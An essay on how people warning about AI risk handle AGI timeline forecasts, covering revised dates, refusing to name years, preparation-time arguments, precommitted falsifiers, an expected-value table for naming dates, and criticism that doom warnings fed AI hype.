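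The revisions come with reasons that outsiders can judge. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can fully automate coding. He cut it from three years of human work to one because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Readers may find that reason thin, but they can see it. In November, Lifland and colleagues set out several forecasting methods. One extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line and put a superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027. Another extended company employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work and gave mid-2028. If both dates pass without one, readers will know which methods to distrust.

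*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a late 2025 post addressed to effective altruists, argues against this course. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of them support AI safety work. The writer accepts that AGI is possible but thinks it is nowhere near. The writer recalls that for about seven years Musk predicted that Teslas would drive themselves within a year or so, and each year he moved the date. The writer sees no easy way to tell when a reasonable adjustment becomes the same mistake repeated.

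A forecaster can push back their date for AGI every year without having made a mistake. Suppose they give AGI a constant 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. Their median is then always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later every year that AGI fails to arrive. The chance of this happening seven years in a row is 48 per cent. But if someone gives even odds of success within a year, and those odds are right, they have only a 1 in 128 chance of missing seven times in a row. Musk seems to have been more confident than that.

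Credibility also depends on whether a forecaster's revisions all go the same way. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's answers to a forecasting question in 2018 implied a median of roughly 2070. By November 2020 he gave even odds that people would lose the chance to change course by 2030. His later revisions have been much smaller and have gone in both directions. His forecasts may have faults, but he has not repeatedly predicted AGI within a year and then postponed it.

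Listeners still misread probabilities. Lifland said on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's name had made people concentrate on the year more than he and his co-authors expected. He thought this was partly good, because many people came to see that AGI could arrive quickly, but some fixed on 2027 exactly. Medians cause trouble of their own. Lifland's median was 2032 for fully automated coding and 2035 for AGI, so a reader might suppose he expected three years between them. His median for the gap was only about 15 months. (Both forecasts include a small chance of very long delays, and adding such forecasts together pushes the later median back.)

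Careful wording can also obscure a warning. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complained that the dry qualifications around this had buried the threat. He thought Hubinger had made the opposite mistake by mentioning a chance of extinction as if it were a "fun little factoid". Wennerberg is only one outsider, but neither man got through to him even though he was willing to believe both were sincere.

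This course has the most experimental support of the four, mainly from the road-salting studies, though their student participants had far more practice with probabilities than people will get with AGI.

### Decline to give a date

Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to say when dangerous AI will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website, they separate easy calls, such as that a technology is coming, from hard ones, such as the year it will arrive. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions and wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. He could not have added that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

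The record of AI forecasts gives advocates of short timelines some support. Between 2021 and 2023, the community estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus for the arrival of the first general AI moved from 2049 to 2033. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people must be able to act while uncertain, because they may not know the date until it is too late.

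Szilard's letter also created urgency by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. An undated warning probably needs a similar reason to act quickly, or officials will deal first with every problem that has a deadline. Yudkowsky and Soares add some urgency by asking people to react soon, but a listener could easily mistake "soon" for a forecast.

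The experiments on overconfidence suggest that declining to give a date may protect an advocate's reputation. But it would equally protect someone whose claim was false, so it gives a listener no reason to trust the advocate. An advocate who gives no date needs to make other predictions that could fail, as Barnett and colleagues asked Yudkowsky and Soares to do.

### Argue from how long preparation takes

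Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". He compares AGI to an asteroid that will hit the Earth decades from now, and argues that nobody would suggest waiting until the year before to think about it. Krueger expects international agreements on AI to take decades, so he considers the work urgent even if dangerous AI is decades away.

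On this argument, the date of AGI matters only relative to the time needed to prepare for it. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and thinks a working treaty will take 25 years should have started on the treaty in 2025. If the forecast then slips to 2055, they have gained only five more years, and nobody has reason to call the earlier warning a false alarm.

The argument can also persuade people who reject short timelines. Toner told Lovely that a lot of people should be working on the problem if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years. Marcus, who has spent years attacking predictions of imminent AGI, thinks even 10 to 20 years is not much time to prepare.

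The asteroid comparison assumes that dangerous AI is on its way, which a sceptic doubts. Astronomers can answer such doubts about an asteroid by showing their calculation of its path. Krueger's estimate that preparation takes "decades" is also a forecast, and it could be as wrong as the founders' dates. Research done 25 years early may prepare people for the wrong kind of machine.

A long lead time does not show that AI deserves money ahead of other problems. In a comment on the post about the AI bubble, one reader argued that a 10 per cent chance of AGI was more than enough to justify the effective altruists' work. Another replied that the money might have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. Whether AI should come first depends on how likely and how bad the other disasters are, and on whether the AI work helps.

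Predictions of near dates can draw funding away from slow preparation. A commenter on Valentine's post pointed out that if every funder believes AGI is ten years away, a project that would pay off in thirty gets no money, even though each funder has chosen sensibly. The case for the argument from preparation time rests on judgement, since no experiment has tested whether it persuades officials better than the alternatives do, or stays more credible after a missed date.

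### Say in advance what would change your mind

In June 2025 Valentine proposed, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, that people worried about AI should stop and reconsider if the world still felt basically the same in 2028. Valentine called this a "collective stop loss order", after an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The aim was for people to commit while they were calm, because after a missed date they would find good reasons to carry on as before.

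Valentine suspected that some of the dread came from old personal pain rather than AI. If so, the danger would always seem to be getting closer but never arrive. Valentine also saw that *AI 2027* might have changed the future it described, so its authors could take an uneventful 2027 as a sign that the warning had worked. Valentine therefore asked people to say beforehand how they would tell a warning that worked from one that was wrong.

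Readers liked the idea of a test more than the choice of 2028. One estimated that about 80 per cent of recorded predictions could still be right after an ordinary 2028. If someone with a median forecast in the 2030s gives such a year an 85 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 99 per cent, its arrival shifts the odds in the sceptic's favour by a factor of less than 1.2. Another reader suggested 2032 or 2034, because by then companies would no longer be able to increase the computing power behind their models as fast as before.

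Valentine objected that ten years is too long to wait before a prediction can be proved wrong. Readers suggested earlier signs, such as whether AI companies had decided by 2027 or 2028 to build training sites that draw five gigawatts of power, and whether their revenue grew fast enough in 2025 and 2026 to pay for larger models. The revenue did grow, which counted in favour of fast progress. Such signs are more useful than a general feeling that things look normal, because sceptics and believers can agree on them beforehand.

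Nobody has tested whether audiences forgive an advocate who sets such a condition and then honours it. They would probably think better of that advocate, and worse of one who ignored the condition.

### What silence costs

An advocate who keeps quiet for fear of being wrong also takes a risk. Let *p* be the chance that a date is right. Let *B* be the benefit of having named it if it is right, compared with giving the same warning without a date, and let *C* be the cost in lost credibility if it is wrong. Naming the date pays when

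*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

A date can be worth naming even if it is probably wrong. If it has a 20% chance of being right, naming it is worthwhile when the benefit of being right is more than four times the harm of being wrong.

The expected benefit shrinks if the warning may come too late to use. If there is only a one in four chance that people who heed it will have time to act, the left-hand side falls to a quarter of its value, and at *p* = 0.2 the benefit of a timely warning must be more than 16 times the cost.

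| Chance that the date is right | Benefit needed, if there is certainly time to act | Benefit needed, with a one in four chance of enough time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times the cost | 76 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 36 times |
| 20% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 50% | Equal to the cost | 4 times |
| 65% | About half the cost | About twice |

An advocate need not wait to be more certain of a date, because a later warning may leave too little time to act. Suppose that today the date has a 20 per cent chance of being right, and people who heed a warning would have an 80 per cent chance of acting in time. The warning is then justified if the benefit of acting in time is more than five times the harm done by a wrong date. If the advocate waits until the date has a 50 per cent chance of being right, but people then have only a 10 per cent chance of acting in time, the benefit has to be more than ten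 times the harm.

A late warning mainly helps with measures people can take quickly. That may be why Lifland and colleagues ask first for an industry-wide pause and only then for an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, also asked for a pause in November when he warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

If an advocate names a date for AGI and it comes later, the advocate may by then have lost the credibility needed to prevent a catastrophe. The chance of preventing a catastrophe by naming the date therefore doesn't automatically outweigh the harm of a miss. Suppose AGI is certain to come eventually and would be equally dangerous whenever it came. If the date has a 20% chance of being right, naming it is justified only if, should the date prove right, doing so would add more than four percentage points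 to the chance of effective action for every point that a miss would later take away.

No one has measured these quantities. Menon and Zhang's survey suggests that *B* may be small among the general public. Lost credibility can also return, which would make *C* smaller. But some of the harm falls on people like Krueger who did not choose the date, so an advocate who considers only their own embarrassment will name dates too readily.

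### Marcus's charge

A warning can also do harm because people believe it. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argued that activists who wanted to slow AI down had only sped it up. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, similarly thinks that talk of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich, and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He adds that it drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and fake pornography, and might leave nobody listening when AGI does arrive.

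Marcus suggests that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for the Pentagon's aggression towards Anthropic in 2026. By his account, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made a deal with OpenAI.

The charge is plausible, because alarm has brought AI funding before, as when Feigenbaum warned about Japan. Valentine, who sympathises with the people Marcus criticises, thinks a training organisation the community founded arguably had its biggest effect on AI by helping to inspire Musk to create OpenAI.

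The amount of money the warnings raised is much harder to estimate. Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that investors put in billions more every time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. He does not separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of the companies' own promises and sales. The heads of those companies gave some of the nearest dates themselves. Marcus has also been wrong about timing. In a 2025 draft, he saw no evidence that AI could outdo scientists and technologists at anything except menial work such as completing lines of code. Within a year, AI agents were programming well enough that Kokotajlo shortened his timelines.

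If Marcus is right about the harm, advocates have a reason to say less about how powerful AI will be and more about what they want done. But he does not show that they should hide what they expect. He accepts that people at the AI companies sincerely believe the technology could kill everyone, and he welcomed Coxon's post for revealing that belief. An advocate who privately expects AGI within three years but talks in public about the distant future misleads the people who must prepare. If the private view came out, it would probably damage trust more than a missed date would.

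Soares argues for openness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks people notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief or asks for much less than the belief would justify. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, would have required little more than annual safety reports from AI companies. The governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be more explicit about extinction. One of them thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of a promising industry, since nobody who feared extinction would ask for annual reports. He admits that he and the drafter each found support for their explanation in the same facts.

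His other evidence is mostly about endorsements for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and famous people they didn't know rarely replied. People who agree to endorse a book are a poor sample of those who have to be persuaded. The drafter of SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements, but pointed out that bluntness that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

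Soares defends frankness about the danger, which does not require certainty about the date. He concedes in a footnote that apparent arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. He and Yudkowsky are blunt about extinction without giving a year. Someone who has a year in mind can be just as blunt about the danger while giving the date as a probability.

Advocates may also misjudge what an audience is ready to hear. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their strongest warning was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe everyone out, and that it might start in as little as three years.
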